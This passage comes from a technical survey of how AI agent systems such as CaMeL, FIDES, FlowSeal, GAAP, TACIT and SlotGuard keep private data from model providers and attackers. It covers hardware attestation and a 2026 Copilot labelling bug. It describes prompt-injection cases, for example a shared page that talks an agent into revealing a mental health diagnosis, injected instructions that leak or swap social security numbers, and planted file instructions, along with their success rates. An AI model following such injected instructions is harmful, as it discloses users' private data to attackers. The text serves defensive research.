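To write this program, the planning model needs Alice's request but not the letter. Kolluri and colleagues note that a plan in CaMeL can't depend on the results that tools return while it runs. FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can inspect a variable and change the plan, but inspecting the variable puts its contents in the model's prompt.

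DeepMind's researchers noticed that this benefits privacy. In a passage that Willison quotes, they write that the planning model's provider "never sees the tool outputs". So unlike Costa and colleagues, they considered the provider as a possible reader. But the passage is only about the planning model's provider, and it comes from a discussion of running the other model on the user's own machine.

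The second line of Alice's program gives the letter to the quarantined model. If P runs both models, P receives the letter and, because it also has Alice's request, can tell what the letter is for. If another provider, Q, runs the quarantined model, Q and its cloud host receive the letter instead. The models are separate in both cases, but the separation keeps the letter from P only in the second case.

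CaMeL's existing capabilities can record that only Alice and Bob may read the letter, so a policy on `query_quarantined_llm` could refuse the call unless the model's provider and host are also allowed readers. However, someone would have to write that policy. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on whether the policies for individual tools are correct and complete, since it has no single rule for all data flows.

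Error messages can also carry data to a planning model. When a program fails, the system might show the model the error and ask for a better program, but Python errors often quote the data that caused them. If a program tries to convert Alice's salary, "90,000 euros", to a whole number, the error message repeats the text, and the next prompt would send it to P. To keep tool results from P, the interpreter has to withhold such messages, or label them like the data they came from and check them before sending.

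An error can leak information even if it contains no text. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that if a program raises an exception only when a secret meets some condition, anyone who sees whether the program failed learns one bit about the secret. They suggest replacing exceptions with structured results, so that the program handles success and failure in the same way. This would help Alice only if P couldn't tell from the next query whether the result was a success or a failure.

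Other systems avoid the problem by limiting retries. SPA, which writes a complete plan before any tool runs, never returns errors to its planning model. If the plan fails, the user's request fails too. ELBA, which has its model write Haskell programs, does return errors, but only from the type checker. Type errors arise before the new program runs, so they can't contain anything it would have read.

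### The assumption in other systems

Zhou and colleagues' ELBA paper mentions one system, GAAP, that protects private data even from the model provider. Most other designs count the provider as part of the agent or do not model it at all.

In ELBA's formal rules, calling an agent produces a program and leaves the rest of the state unchanged, much like a query in FIDES. The rules therefore don't record the prompt when ELBA starts a second agent to read Alice's letter.

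ELBA may still send less text to the provider than an ordinary agent, because its programs can sort and filter data locally without showing it to a model. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 tasks in which an agent had to find references on a computer science topic. A conventional agent with a web search tool used about 65 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) as ELBA. These tasks involved public data and used different tools, so the ratio is weak evidence about private files.

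FlowSeal makes the assumption explicit. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a defence for cases where someone talks an agent into revealing personal data. In the paper's main example, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental health diagnosis, which his ex-wife Emily wants to learn. Emily creates a shared page and asks the agent to fill in its section. The agent treats the request as ordinary teamwork and writes about Mark's health. Attacks of this kind leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items under an earlier defence that relied on instructions in the prompt, and 0.5% under FlowSeal.

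FlowSeal has three levels of confidentiality:

⊥ ⊑ agent ⊑ ⊤.

Mark's records are at the top level, ⊤, and the agent's working memory is at the middle level. The bottom level, ⊥, is for external sinks, which Shim and colleagues define as any destination other than the agent and the person the data belongs to. They describe the agent as a trusted assistant together with the language model behind it, so the model's provider isn't an external sink.

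FlowSeal's check also uses a model. When Jane's agent tries to write to someone whom Mark hasn't approved, such as Emily, FlowSeal sends a separate model the proposed message and the full text of the relevant protected records, including Mark's diagnosis. This model answers SAFE or BLOCKED. The check therefore gives a model provider another copy of the diagnosis, and it adds a new reader if the two models have different providers.

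In their tests, Shim and colleagues accessed some models through AWS Bedrock and one through the router OpenRouter. The test scenarios were simulated, but anyone who deployed FlowSeal with a router would have to count the router as a reader of the diagnosis too. FlowSeal's confidentiality theorem covers writes to external destinations, which don't include the call to the checking model.

SPA gives its planning model less data than any of the other systems except CaMeL. The model receives the user's request, a list of tools and short descriptions of results from earlier requests. For example, if the agent fetches an invoice from Acme on Monday and the user asks it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", the planning model receives a description of the stored invoice and writes a plan that uses it. The invoice itself stays in storage until the plan runs.

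SPA could still reuse stored results that were hidden. In tests with several requests in a row and the label checks on, it retrieved the right earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available. Girrens and Wang call the descriptions trusted, which is a claim about integrity. The descriptions also need confidentiality labels, because they go to the planning model's provider too. For example, P would learn from the description "offer letter from Acme" that Alice may be changing jobs.

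| System | How it treats those who see prompts | What the planning model receives | Which model reads hidden or private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Assumes that no attacker directly sees them | The request, variable names, results that the scaffold doesn't hide, and anything it inspects | The planning model after `inspect`, or the quarantined model |
| CaMeL | Recognises the planning model's provider as a privacy concern | The request, but no tool results | The quarantined model |
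| ELBA | Leaves prompts out of the events it reasons about | The task and any data that a program puts in the prompt | The model behind each further agent |
| FlowSeal | Counts the model as part of the trusted agent | Whatever the agent reads | The agent's own model and the checking model |
| SPA | Assumes that its quarantined model has no external effects | The request, the tool list and descriptions of stored results | The quarantined model |

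### Why AgentDojo scores don't test this

Several of these systems report results on AgentDojo, which simulates workspaces, bank accounts, travel sites and chat channels. It scores each run on whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Costa and colleagues found 152 successful attacks on a basic agent without policy checks and none on FIDES with the checks on. This is good evidence about tool calls, but the basic agent also sent the emails it read to its model provider, and AgentDojo doesn't count that as a failure.

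The measures researchers have added have the same gap. Costa and colleagues define a task by the sequences of actions that solve it, and they allow any number of queries between the other actions. An agent that sends a letter to P once can therefore solve the task as well as one that sends it fifty times. Kolluri and colleagues measure how often an agent needs human approval, which they call its human-in-the-loop load. They count only tool calls that break a policy, so sending P a prompt it is not allowed to read adds nothing to the total.

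AgentDojo also has no labels that would show which prompts are acceptable, so Costa and colleagues had to add their own. They suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its readers. The provider is normally neither, so if the scaffold used these labels to enforce D ⊆ R on every query, a basic agent would have to stop after reading its first email. The published task-completion rates don't measure how useful any of these agents would be under this rule.

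The attack scores may no longer be good evidence even about prompt injection. When Zhou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's chat tasks on four recent models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4, both CaMeL and ELBA resisted every standard attack with their policies switched off. To test the model call, researchers would need labels that name the companies behind each model and a log of every prompt. They could then count how many prompts contained data those companies were not allowed to read, and how many tasks the agent could still complete when the scaffold blocked those prompts.

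### Should the provider simply be trusted?

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the provider out. An agent needs a model, and a customer who signs a contract with P has presumably decided to let P see some data. Prompt injection is also a more open-ended threat, since anyone who can email Alice can try it, so researchers may prefer to solve it first.

The best argument is that the provider may already have the data. Microsoft describes a user named Alex whose agent answers his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has asked about them. After the agent reads both emails, its reply has the label

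{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. Microsoft isn't in any of these sets. But if Microsoft hosts Alex's mailbox, it already stores both emails. Microsoft's sample code for a different agent runs the planning model and the quarantined model through Foundry, the company's own model service. If Alex's agent does the same, and Microsoft also runs the models, its prompts may not reach any company that didn't have the emails before.

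This is a good reason to let the prompt through, and the place to record it is the label. If Microsoft hosts the emails and may process them, it belongs in their reader sets:

{Alex, Priya, Microsoft} ∩ {Alex, Marco, Microsoft} = {Alex, Microsoft}.

The scaffold can now send the emails to a model that Microsoft runs, and Marco still can't have the sales figures. Alex notices no difference. (The principal here should be Microsoft's model service, so that the label doesn't also allow the agent to email the figures to someone who works at Microsoft.)

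Trusting the provider with all data means adding the recipients in D to every reader set R, so the check becomes D ⊆ R ∪ D and can never fail. This is correct for Alex's mailbox, but wrong for a file that exists only on his laptop or for documents covered by a client contract that forbids sending them to outside AI companies.

The argument from hosting can also stop holding without anyone noticing. If a developer switches the agent to one of the Claude models in Foundry, Alex's emails go to Anthropic, which doesn't host them. An agent that trusts its provider would still send the next prompt, but a scaffold with the label {Alex, Microsoft} and an up-to-date list of recipients would refuse to send it.

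## What happens when an agent system treats the provider as an outside party?

GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), published in April 2026, is an agent system that treats the model provider as a possible adversary. The attacker in its threat model reads everything the agent sends to the model, controls the model's answers, and runs some or all of the outside services the agent uses. GAAP guarantees that this attacker learns none of the user's private data except what the user has permitted. It treats the provider as another outside service, so the agent needs the same kind of permission to send the provider a file as to email that file to a stranger.

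GAAP runs wherever the scaffold runs, ideally on the user's own computer. A provider that hosts the whole agent could run GAAP in its own cloud. GAAP would still protect against prompt injection there, but the user would have to trust the provider to operate it honestly.

### The model gets names without values

GAAP keeps a private data store that pairs each key with a value, such as "date of birth" with "1/1/2000". The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools and the list of keys, but none of the values. The user should also leave private values out of the request, for example by asking whether someone "of my age" may vote instead of typing the age.

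If a task needs a value that isn't in the store, GAAP prompts the user for it and saves the answer. The user can refuse to create a key, which is useful because the provider sees the keys and some, such as "oncologist's phone number", would be revealing. A later version of GAAP can also search the user's files for a missing value. But a model has to read the matching file to extract the value, so the search saves the user from typing it only if they let the provider see the file.

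The model answers with a program, as in CaMeL, and GAAP runs it. Every private value in the program carries taints, labels that record which private items it came from. GAAP taints a value from the store with its key, and a file's text with the file's path. It also treats the output of any other tool as private, unless an annotation (a short description of how the tool handles data) marks it as public. In the April prototype, the program analyser Pyre works out which private items could reach each tool call.

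### One permission for each item and recipient

Each row in the permission database records "allow" or "deny" for one pair of a private item and an outside party. Before a tool call, GAAP looks up every item in the call's taints for every party that would receive the data. It lets the call proceed if every row is "allow" and blocks it if any row is "deny". If a row is missing, GAAP pauses the program, asks the user, and stores the answer unless the user allows the disclosure "just once".

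This is the rule for prompts, applied to private items instead of whole messages. In GAAP, it also covers the models. A program can contact a model in two ways, and GAAP handles both as tool calls. One sends a question and data to a quarantined model and gets back an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. The other, called multi-shot execution, sends data to the planning model so it can write a new program. The answer or new program inherits the taints of whatever the model received.

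GAAP's developers give the example of a user who wants to send a completed annual report to a manager. The model's program does the following:

1. It looks up the user's name in the store and asks for the manager's email address, which isn't there yet.
2. It reads the report from a file.
3. It asks the quarantined model whether the report still needs work. GAAP checks that the user allows this model to receive the file.
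4. If the report is complete, the program emails it. GAAP checks the name and the file against the email's recipients.
5. If numbers are missing, the program sends the report to the planning model and asks it to fill them in. GAAP checks that the planning model may receive the file.

Steps 3 and 5 may send the report to the same company. If so, the permission database should use one name for both models. Otherwise a user could refuse to share the report with the planning model and still give it to the company through the quarantined model.

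If Alice tells GAAP that P may not read offer.txt, GAAP blocks the call to P's quarantined model, and Bob still has no summary.

### Data that comes back later

Private data can also leave the system, return, and leave again. Suppose the agent checks Alice in for a flight and gives the airline her passport number. A week later it fetches the booking confirmation, which may contain the number. If the agent treats the confirmation as the airline's data, it could forward the passport number to a hotel without asking Alice.

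GAAP prevents this with a disclosure log, which records each item released, the recipient, the time and the tool call. When data from the airline is about to go somewhere else, GAAP treats it as if it may contain anything the airline has received and checks the permissions for all of those items. An annotation can narrow this down, for example by specifying that a restaurant's ordering service never returns the customer's password.

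The log also covers files, so if one task writes Alice's social security number into a file, a later task that reads the file gets text with the same taint. The log records disclosures to the model provider P, so Alice can look up which of her data P has received. It does not record anything she uploads to a service without using GAAP.

### When the model has to read the file

In one test task, the user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in a file called information.txt. The file contains directions for getting a restaurant's menu and ordering a coffee. The planning model can't write a program for this in advance, because it hasn't seen the file's contents.

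The model's first program reads the file and prepares to send its text back to the planning model. GAAP then stops and prompts the user for permission to share information.txt with the provider. Once the user agrees, the model reads the instructions and writes a second program, which orders the coffee. CaMeL can't complete tasks like this because it runs only one program per task.

The second program is tainted by information.txt. If an attacker had added an instruction to email a bank statement to a stranger, GAAP would ask the user before sending the statement. But GAAP protects only confidentiality. An instruction to order ten coffees instead of one could succeed, because it need not disclose more than the user has already allowed the restaurant to have.

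If the user refuses, the task fails because the planning model never learns what to do. GAAP's developers attribute part of its usefulness to multi-shot execution, and the provider reads any private data a program sends this way.

### How GAAP did in tests

For the April evaluation, the developers assembled 20 tasks that used up to 48 tools, with GPT-5 as the model. They ran three prompt injection attacks:

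- **SSN-leak** told the agent to add the user's social security number to every tool call.
- **Phone-leak** told it to put the user's phone number into every email.
- **SSN-swap** told it to use the social security number wherever it needed the phone number.

None of the attacks succeeded against GAAP. The developers compared it with an unprotected agent, with a second model that judged each tool call, and with Conseca, an earlier system in which an isolated model writes the rules for tool calls. The judging model and Conseca both let some Phone-leak attacks through and stopped none of the SSN-swap attacks, in which the stolen number looks like an ordinary phone number. SSN-swap applied to only two of the tasks (10%).

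| System | SSN-leak attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, GAAP's own 20 | Tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 75% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| GAAP | 0% | 76.0% | 64.6% |
| Judge model | 15% | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| Conseca | 0% | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| CaMeL, one attempt | – | – | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, up to ten attempts | – | – | 71.0% |

GAAP lost five percentage points on its own tasks and about 15 on AgentDojo. CaMeL outperformed GAAP only when CaMeL could rewrite a failed program. The developers think CaMeL's single-attempt score is the fairer comparison, because retries can run the same tool several times. A single attempt is also better for privacy, because retries can expose private data to the planning model through error messages.

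These attacks all tried to get data out through tools. The developers report no test of whether a hostile provider could get data it had no permission to read, so protection against the provider depends on the design argument. According to that argument, private values enter a program only through the store or a tool and leave only through a tool call. GAAP treats its later calls to models as tool calls, so it checks those too. It doesn't check the first prompt, but it puts no private values in it. The argument is convincing if the taint analysis is right, but a bug that dropped a taint would let GAAP send the data to P without asking.

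The completion rates also depend on the user's cooperation. In a later evaluation, the developers wrote that no task in their own suite failed because they had to refuse a permission. This is good evidence that taints don't spread far enough to make the system unusable, but it doesn't show how many tasks could still be completed if Alice refused every request to share a file with P.

### How often GAAP has to ask

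In the April tests, GAAP needed 55 permissions for the tasks and grouped them into 39 requests to the user, while Conseca made five. The later evaluation used 100 tasks, 80 of them variations on the original 20. GAAP made 1.5 requests per task with its permission database and 3.8 without it, because with the database the user doesn't have to answer the same question twice.

Leaving out permissions to share data with the model reduced the 1.5 requests to 0.8, so nearly half of the questions existed only because GAAP treats the model as an outside party. One early task triggered 57 requests without the database, 14 of them about the model, and seven with it. A user who faces several questions in one task may still stop reading them, and the guarantee covers only what the user refuses to share. Permissions help with repeated work, but each new file raises a new question.

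GAAP's effect on running time is less certain. It added 13% in the April tests. In later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a redesigned language for the model's programs, GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent. Much of the overhead comes from planning ahead, since the model writes branches for situations that never arise. Over two full benchmarks, GAAP's model calls cost 2.9 times as much as the unprotected agent's.

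### What the guarantee leaves out

GAAP gives no guarantee for private data that the user types into a request. If Alice writes "my new salary is 90,000 euros, is that fair?", the provider receives the figure without GAAP asking her permission. The provider also learns metadata, such as when she makes her requests and in what order.

The guarantee is also vague about who the provider is. A permission can name any party with a precise identifier, such as a web domain or an email address, and an annotation can attach several parties to one call, such as the recipient of an email and the email service. An annotation could likewise list P and its cloud host C as separate recipients of a prompt. But GAAP's developers treat the model provider as a single party and don't describe separate entries for its subprocessors. If Alice allows P to read her calendar, her permission in effect also covers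 C and any company P adds later. Separating them would require an annotation for the model call that somebody keeps up to date.

### Sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

GAAP is a research prototype, but companies already use sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365, which are tags such as "Personal" or "Highly Confidential" on files and emails. An administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that prohibits Copilot, Microsoft 365's AI assistant, from processing anything with a given label. According to Microsoft, Copilot doesn't access the content of such an item, although its answers can still cite the item as a source.

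The trade publication *Office 365 for IT Pros* tried this with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" (*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026). Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content. The rule therefore hid the email's text but not its existence.

The rule removes Copilot from the reader set of every item with the label, but people who could already open the item still can. This comes close to labeling the provider, but the rule names a Microsoft product rather than Microsoft itself, which may already store the file.

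The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails from before 2025, and a change to it can take four hours to apply. It also used to cover only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's own storage services. According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, the software looked up a file's label through the file's address in one of those services, so it couldn't find the label of a file on a laptop. Microsoft changed the Office programs to pass the label along themselves, and planned to finish the rollout by late April 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026).

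### The fault of early 2026

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was using emails labeled confidential even though a DLP rule forbade it. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labeled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, and GMX later reported that it had been deployed worldwide.

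The labels were in place and the rule was correct, but the software didn't apply the rule in the Drafts and Sent Items folders. The failure may be minor for drafts, which only their author has seen, but it is harder to excuse for Sent Items. As Office 365 for IT Pros pointed out, confidential messages routinely end up there, so it looks like an easy place to test the rule. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the folder presumably exposed whole threads, including other people's messages.

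TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails* quotes Microsoft's defence that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". This is reasonable if the only readers are people in the customer's organisation, because Copilot showed users their own emails. But the rule was there to keep the text from Copilot, whose model has to read an email before Copilot can summarise it, so the disclosure that the rule was meant to prevent had happened before any summary appeared on the screen.

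### A label on the file or a taint on the text

The DLP rule checks the label on a stored item, while GAAP tracks the text as it moves through the program. Suppose an agent extracts the salary from Alice's offer letter and saves it in a new note. Under GAAP, the note keeps the letter's taint, and a later task needs permission for the letter before it can send the note to P. The DLP rule checks the note's own label, so if nobody has labeled the note, Copilot may read the salary.

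Neither system tracks text that a person copies by hand. If Alice pastes a paragraph of the letter into a request, GAAP treats it as public. Microsoft, unlike GAAP, can check typed text for recognisable patterns such as credit card numbers, but it would miss an ordinary sentence about a job offer. Its DLP tools don't scan files that a user uploads with a prompt.

The two systems also fail differently in cases nobody planned for. GAAP assumes that a tool's output is private, so a missing annotation leads to an unnecessary question. The DLP rule covers only the items and places that Microsoft supports, so anything else, such as a calendar invitation, goes to Copilot unnoticed.

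GAAP's precautions wouldn't have helped Microsoft's customers in January, though. GAAP can stop a file on Alice's laptop from reaching P because the file has to pass through her scaffold first. But when Microsoft both stores the mailbox and runs the assistant, the email can reach the model without passing through any software the customer controls.

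## How can an agent use data that its provider may not read?

Alice still wants Bob to have a summary of offer.txt, a letter that only the two of them may read. FIDES and GAAP can give P's model a name for the letter instead of its text, but some model has to read the text to summarise it, and P's model is not allowed to.

Alice has four options. A model on her own laptop can read the letter. Her scaffold can remove the private parts before it sends the letter to P. P can run its model on hardware meant to keep P from reading the letter. Or the scaffold can send P only a very short answer about the letter, such as yes or no. The options differ in whom Alice has to trust and in whether she has to change the letter's label.

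### A local model reads the letter

Summarising a letter is easier than planning a task, so a smaller model may be good enough for it. The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, makes this argument about the quarantined model and adds that it "can potentially also be run locally on the user's machine". Willison concludes that a hosted model could direct the work while the private data stays on the user's device. Neither passage reports a system that worked this way.

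TACIT, an agent system from Lausanne, divides the work between a hosted model and a separate local model. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that the hosted model may cooperate fully with an attacker, but they trust the local model to read confidential files. The hosted model writes short programs in Scala, which TACIT compiles and runs on the user's side.

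When a program reads a file from a folder marked as classified, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can work on the wrapped text but can't take it out:

- `map` applies a function to the text and wraps the result. The function must be pure, which means that it can't write to a file, use the network or affect anything else outside itself.
- `chat` gives the wrapped text to the local model and wraps the answer.
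- Printing a wrapped value adds only `Classified(****)` to the conversation with the hosted model.

Before the program runs, the Scala compiler checks that a function is pure. In Odersky and colleagues' design, a program needs a capability, such as a file handle, for each thing it does to the outside world. A function's type lists the capabilities it holds, and `map` accepts only functions whose list is empty. TACIT also forbids language features that could prevent the compiler from tracking a capability.

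For Alice's letter, P's model might write this program:

```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/home/alice") {
  val letter = readClassified("/home/alice/private/offer.txt")
  chat(letter.map(t => s"Summarise this: $t"))
}
println(summary)
```

TACIT shows the summary on Alice's terminal but returns `Classified(****)` to P's model. If Alice then asks how long the summary is, a second program in the same session can compute the length from the stored value and show it to her without revealing it to P.

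The letter's label stays the same. Only Alice can read the local model's prompt, and {Alice} ⊆ {Alice, Bob}, so the check passes. The prompts to P contain nothing derived from the letter's text.

TACIT also blocks most implicit flows. For example, a program can't make contacting P depend on whether the salary is above 60,000, because the result of that comparison is wrapped too. But Odersky and colleagues don't cover timing. A program could take longer when the salary is high, and P could measure the delay.

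Sending the summary to Bob takes more work. The `Classified` wrapper doesn't record who may read the text, and the email tools that Odersky and colleagues wrote for their tests accept only plain text as the body. Alice would have to forward the summary herself, or someone would have to add an email tool that accepts wrapped text and checks that Bob may read it. Odersky and colleagues leave such controlled releases to future work.

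Alice has to trust the compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the programs, and the local model. She also has to trust whoever configured the system, because the types ensure that `chat` gives the letter only to the model behind it but don't determine where that model runs. If an administrator connected `chat` to P's service, the same program would compile and P would receive the letter.

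### How well TACIT worked

Odersky and colleagues tested two hosted models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, on a software project with a folder of access keys and confidential documents. They ran each model through 131 trials with the wrapper and 131 without it. In 120 of each 131, the user made a legitimate request, such as summarising a confidential incident report, while an attacker used text to try to extract secrets. In the other 11, the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to be entitled to them.

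With the wrapper, neither model revealed a secret in any trial. Without it, Sonnet revealed secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Both models also completed more of the legitimate requests with the wrapper. Sonnet's completion rate rose from 83.3% to 99.2%, and MiniMax's rose from 88.3% to 90.0%.

These figures count only secrets that appeared in the agent's output. In the trials without the wrapper, the hosted model could have received a secret without repeating it, and the trial would still have counted as a success. The provider may therefore have received more secrets than the figures include.

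Results on AgentDojo were less favourable. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the workspace tasks and 48% of the chat tasks, compared with 81% and 69% for CaMeL. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' results comparable, which is a fairer description of the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other model they tested. One reason for the gap may be that TACIT wraps the results of every email search, so the hosted model can't read an email to decide what to do next.

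Writing Scala did not by itself hurt the models much. On customer service tasks without classified data, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming tasks, MiniMax scored 1.7 points lower with TACIT. The harder requirement for Alice is a computer that can run a good enough local model.

### Placeholders replace the private parts

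If Alice doesn't have such a computer, her scaffold could replace the private details in the letter before sending it to P, then restore them in the answer. SlotGuard does this for coding agents, whose prompts are full of file paths and access keys. Xia and Park assume that the provider runs the model honestly but may keep what it receives.

SlotGuard works as follows:

1. It searches each message for private values before the message joins the conversation history. Fixed rules find file paths, email addresses, computer names and common forms of access keys. An optional small model on the user's computer can suggest others, such as a customer's name in a filename.
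2. It replaces paths and names with typed placeholders. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The model can still tell that this is a PDF in a legal folder.
3. It replaces each access key with a random string in the same format. A command that contains the key therefore still looks valid to the model.
4. It stores every replacement in a table for the session and uses the same one whenever the value returns. It also looks for pieces and simple variants of values it has already hidden.
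5. When the model requests a tool call, SlotGuard looks up the placeholders, checks that they have the right type and stay within the allowed folders, and restores the real values on the user's computer.

The placeholders' internal identifiers need to be consistent without giving away the values. SlotGuard computes them as

u(v) = HMAC_k(type of v, v),

where v is the private value, k is a secret key for the session, and HMAC is a standard function whose output can't be predicted without the key. The same path gets the same identifier throughout a session and a different one in the next, so P can't link two sessions by comparing identifiers. It may still be able to link them from the surrounding text.

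The redacted letter is derived from the original, so its label is still {Alice, Bob}. Sending it to P requires declassifying it to {Alice, Bob, P, C}. SlotGuard would need Alice's authority to do this, much as the totaller in Myers and Liskov's bank example needs the customer's. Alice has to trust SlotGuard to find everything that needs redacting.

### What SlotGuard hides and what it misses

Xia and Park first tested SlotGuard on 30 artificial sessions with 9,229 file paths. Unprotected prompts exposed 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive. SlotGuard removed all of these characters and kept the file extension in 93.6% of the paths.

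They also planted 852 access keys and similar secrets in 200 sessions. Replacing only the secrets that appeared whole left 200 of them (23.5%) exposed, because those were split into pieces that P could have put back together. When SlotGuard also searched for pieces and variants, it left none exposed.

Xia and Park next tested whether models could still do their work. They compared SlotGuard with generic labels such as `API_KEY` and with placeholders in the style of VibeGuard, an existing redaction tool. These placeholders name the type of value but don't preserve its shape. The table shows how many of 200 artificial tasks each model completed.

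| Model | Original text | Generic labels | VibeGuard-style placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5 | 77 | 179 |
| GPT-5.4 | 200 | 5 | 41 | 196 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 200 | 5 | 43 | 200 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 187 | 5 | 63 | 187 |

The results were similar on 160 items based on a benchmark of office work, although these items tested only whether the model selected the right file. With SlotGuard, three of the models matched their scores on the original text, and DeepSeek scored 7.5 percentage points lower.

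This is good evidence that the shape of a value matters to a model. The evidence for privacy is weaker, because Xia and Park wrote the private data themselves and knew what to look for. On a separate set of 30 filenames, SlotGuard's rules found only 40% of the sensitive ones. Adding the small local model raised this to 100%. However, a call to that model takes about 0.75 seconds, while the rules process a whole turn in about 14 microseconds.

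In another test, SlotGuard stopped all but one of 24 difficult inputs. It missed the path `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, where an administrator's private login key is often stored. Xia and Park didn't test whether a determined attacker could work out hidden values from the surrounding text.

That text would be a serious problem for Alice. Suppose her letter reads, "Acme is pleased to offer you the post of head of research at 90,000 euros." The local model might flag Acme as a company name, but the salary isn't a path, an address or an access key, so SlotGuard's rules wouldn't replace it. Even if they did, P would still learn that somebody had offered Alice a job as head of research, and removing that as well would leave little to summarise.

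Placeholders work better when the private details are incidental to the task, such as a username in an error message. The tool calls still need their own label check, because SlotGuard doesn't stop an attacker from tricking the agent into emailing the restored values to a stranger.

### Hardware that keeps the operator out

If Alice needs a large hosted model to read the whole letter, P could use confidential computing and run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest, including the operating system. The operator can start a TEE or shut it down, but isn't supposed to be able to look inside.

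Alice can't inspect P's machines, so she needs evidence that the right program is running in a real TEE. Attestation provides it:

1. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic checksum of the code it has loaded.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. Alice's scaffold verifies the signature and compares the measurement with that of a program she has decided to trust.
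4. If they match, the scaffold opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE and sends the prompt.

WhatsApp uses this approach for AI features such as message summaries, because its owner, Meta, is not supposed to be able to read users' messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the service, which uses confidential computing on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the phone first gets an anonymous credential to prove that it is running the real app. It then connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address from Meta, and checks the attestation before sending any messages.

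Alice would name the attested program E, rather than P, as a reader of the letter. The letter's label becomes {Alice, Bob, E}, and the recipients of the prompt are D = {E} instead of {P, C}. This declassification is justified only if the hardware works and E doesn't pass the letter on. If either assumption fails, P and C belong in D again.

E should stand for one exact version of the program. When P updates the software, the measurement changes, and the scaffold should refuse to send the letter until someone reviews the new version. A list of recipients needs the same kind of maintenance when P adds a subprocessor, but the scaffold can detect a software change without waiting for P to announce it.

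### What can go wrong with attestation

A valid measurement shows which code started, but that code can still have mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's service before launch and found 28 issues. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), rates eight of them as high severity, including the lack of any guarantee that an attestation was fresh. Without that guarantee, an attacker may be able to present an old attestation from a machine that has since been compromised.

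Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that some of the serious flaws could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. Its first lesson is never to trust data that the measurement, a checksum, doesn't cover. For example, if a program reads a settings file outside the measurement, someone could change what the program does without changing the checksum. Meta fixed all 28 issues before release, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026). The audit still suggests that a company can use sound hardware and build a service that leaks.

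Google's Private AI Compute gives phones access to larger models in the cloud. Google runs these models on its own chips, so users have to rely on Google's hardware to keep Google from reading their data, whereas WhatsApp's users can rely on AMD and Nvidia to keep Meta out. Google describes its chips' protection as comparable to that of a typical TEE. It allows only attested programs on the machines that run the models and states that administrators can't get into them.

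NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes the security firm's review of selected parts of this system. The firm found a timing leak that could sometimes reveal which user had sent a request, as well as three issues with attestation, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google considered the timing leak a low risk because so many people use the service at once.

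The chips' protection can also fail. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this kind of protection on Intel and AMD processors by attaching an inexpensive device to the server's memory. The operator or its cloud host has that access, so Alice still depends on physical security and honest technicians at C. Even so, far fewer people could read her letter than if P processed it in the ordinary way.

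### Bringing the provider's model to the laptop

Attested hardware can also be in the user's own device. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) runs the agent, the model and outside companies' applications on that device, each in its own TEE. Each company checks its TEE's attestation over the network before sending in its private code or model.

AgenTEE protects each company's property from the device and from the other companies. Its attestation assures the model's owner that the user can't copy the model, whereas attestation in WhatsApp's service assures users that Meta can't read their messages.

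Alice could still benefit from AgenTEE. P may refuse to let customers download its best model because they might copy it. If AgenTEE prevents copying, P might let the model run on Alice's laptop, where it could read her letter without sending it anywhere. D would then be {Alice}, and the label wouldn't have to change.

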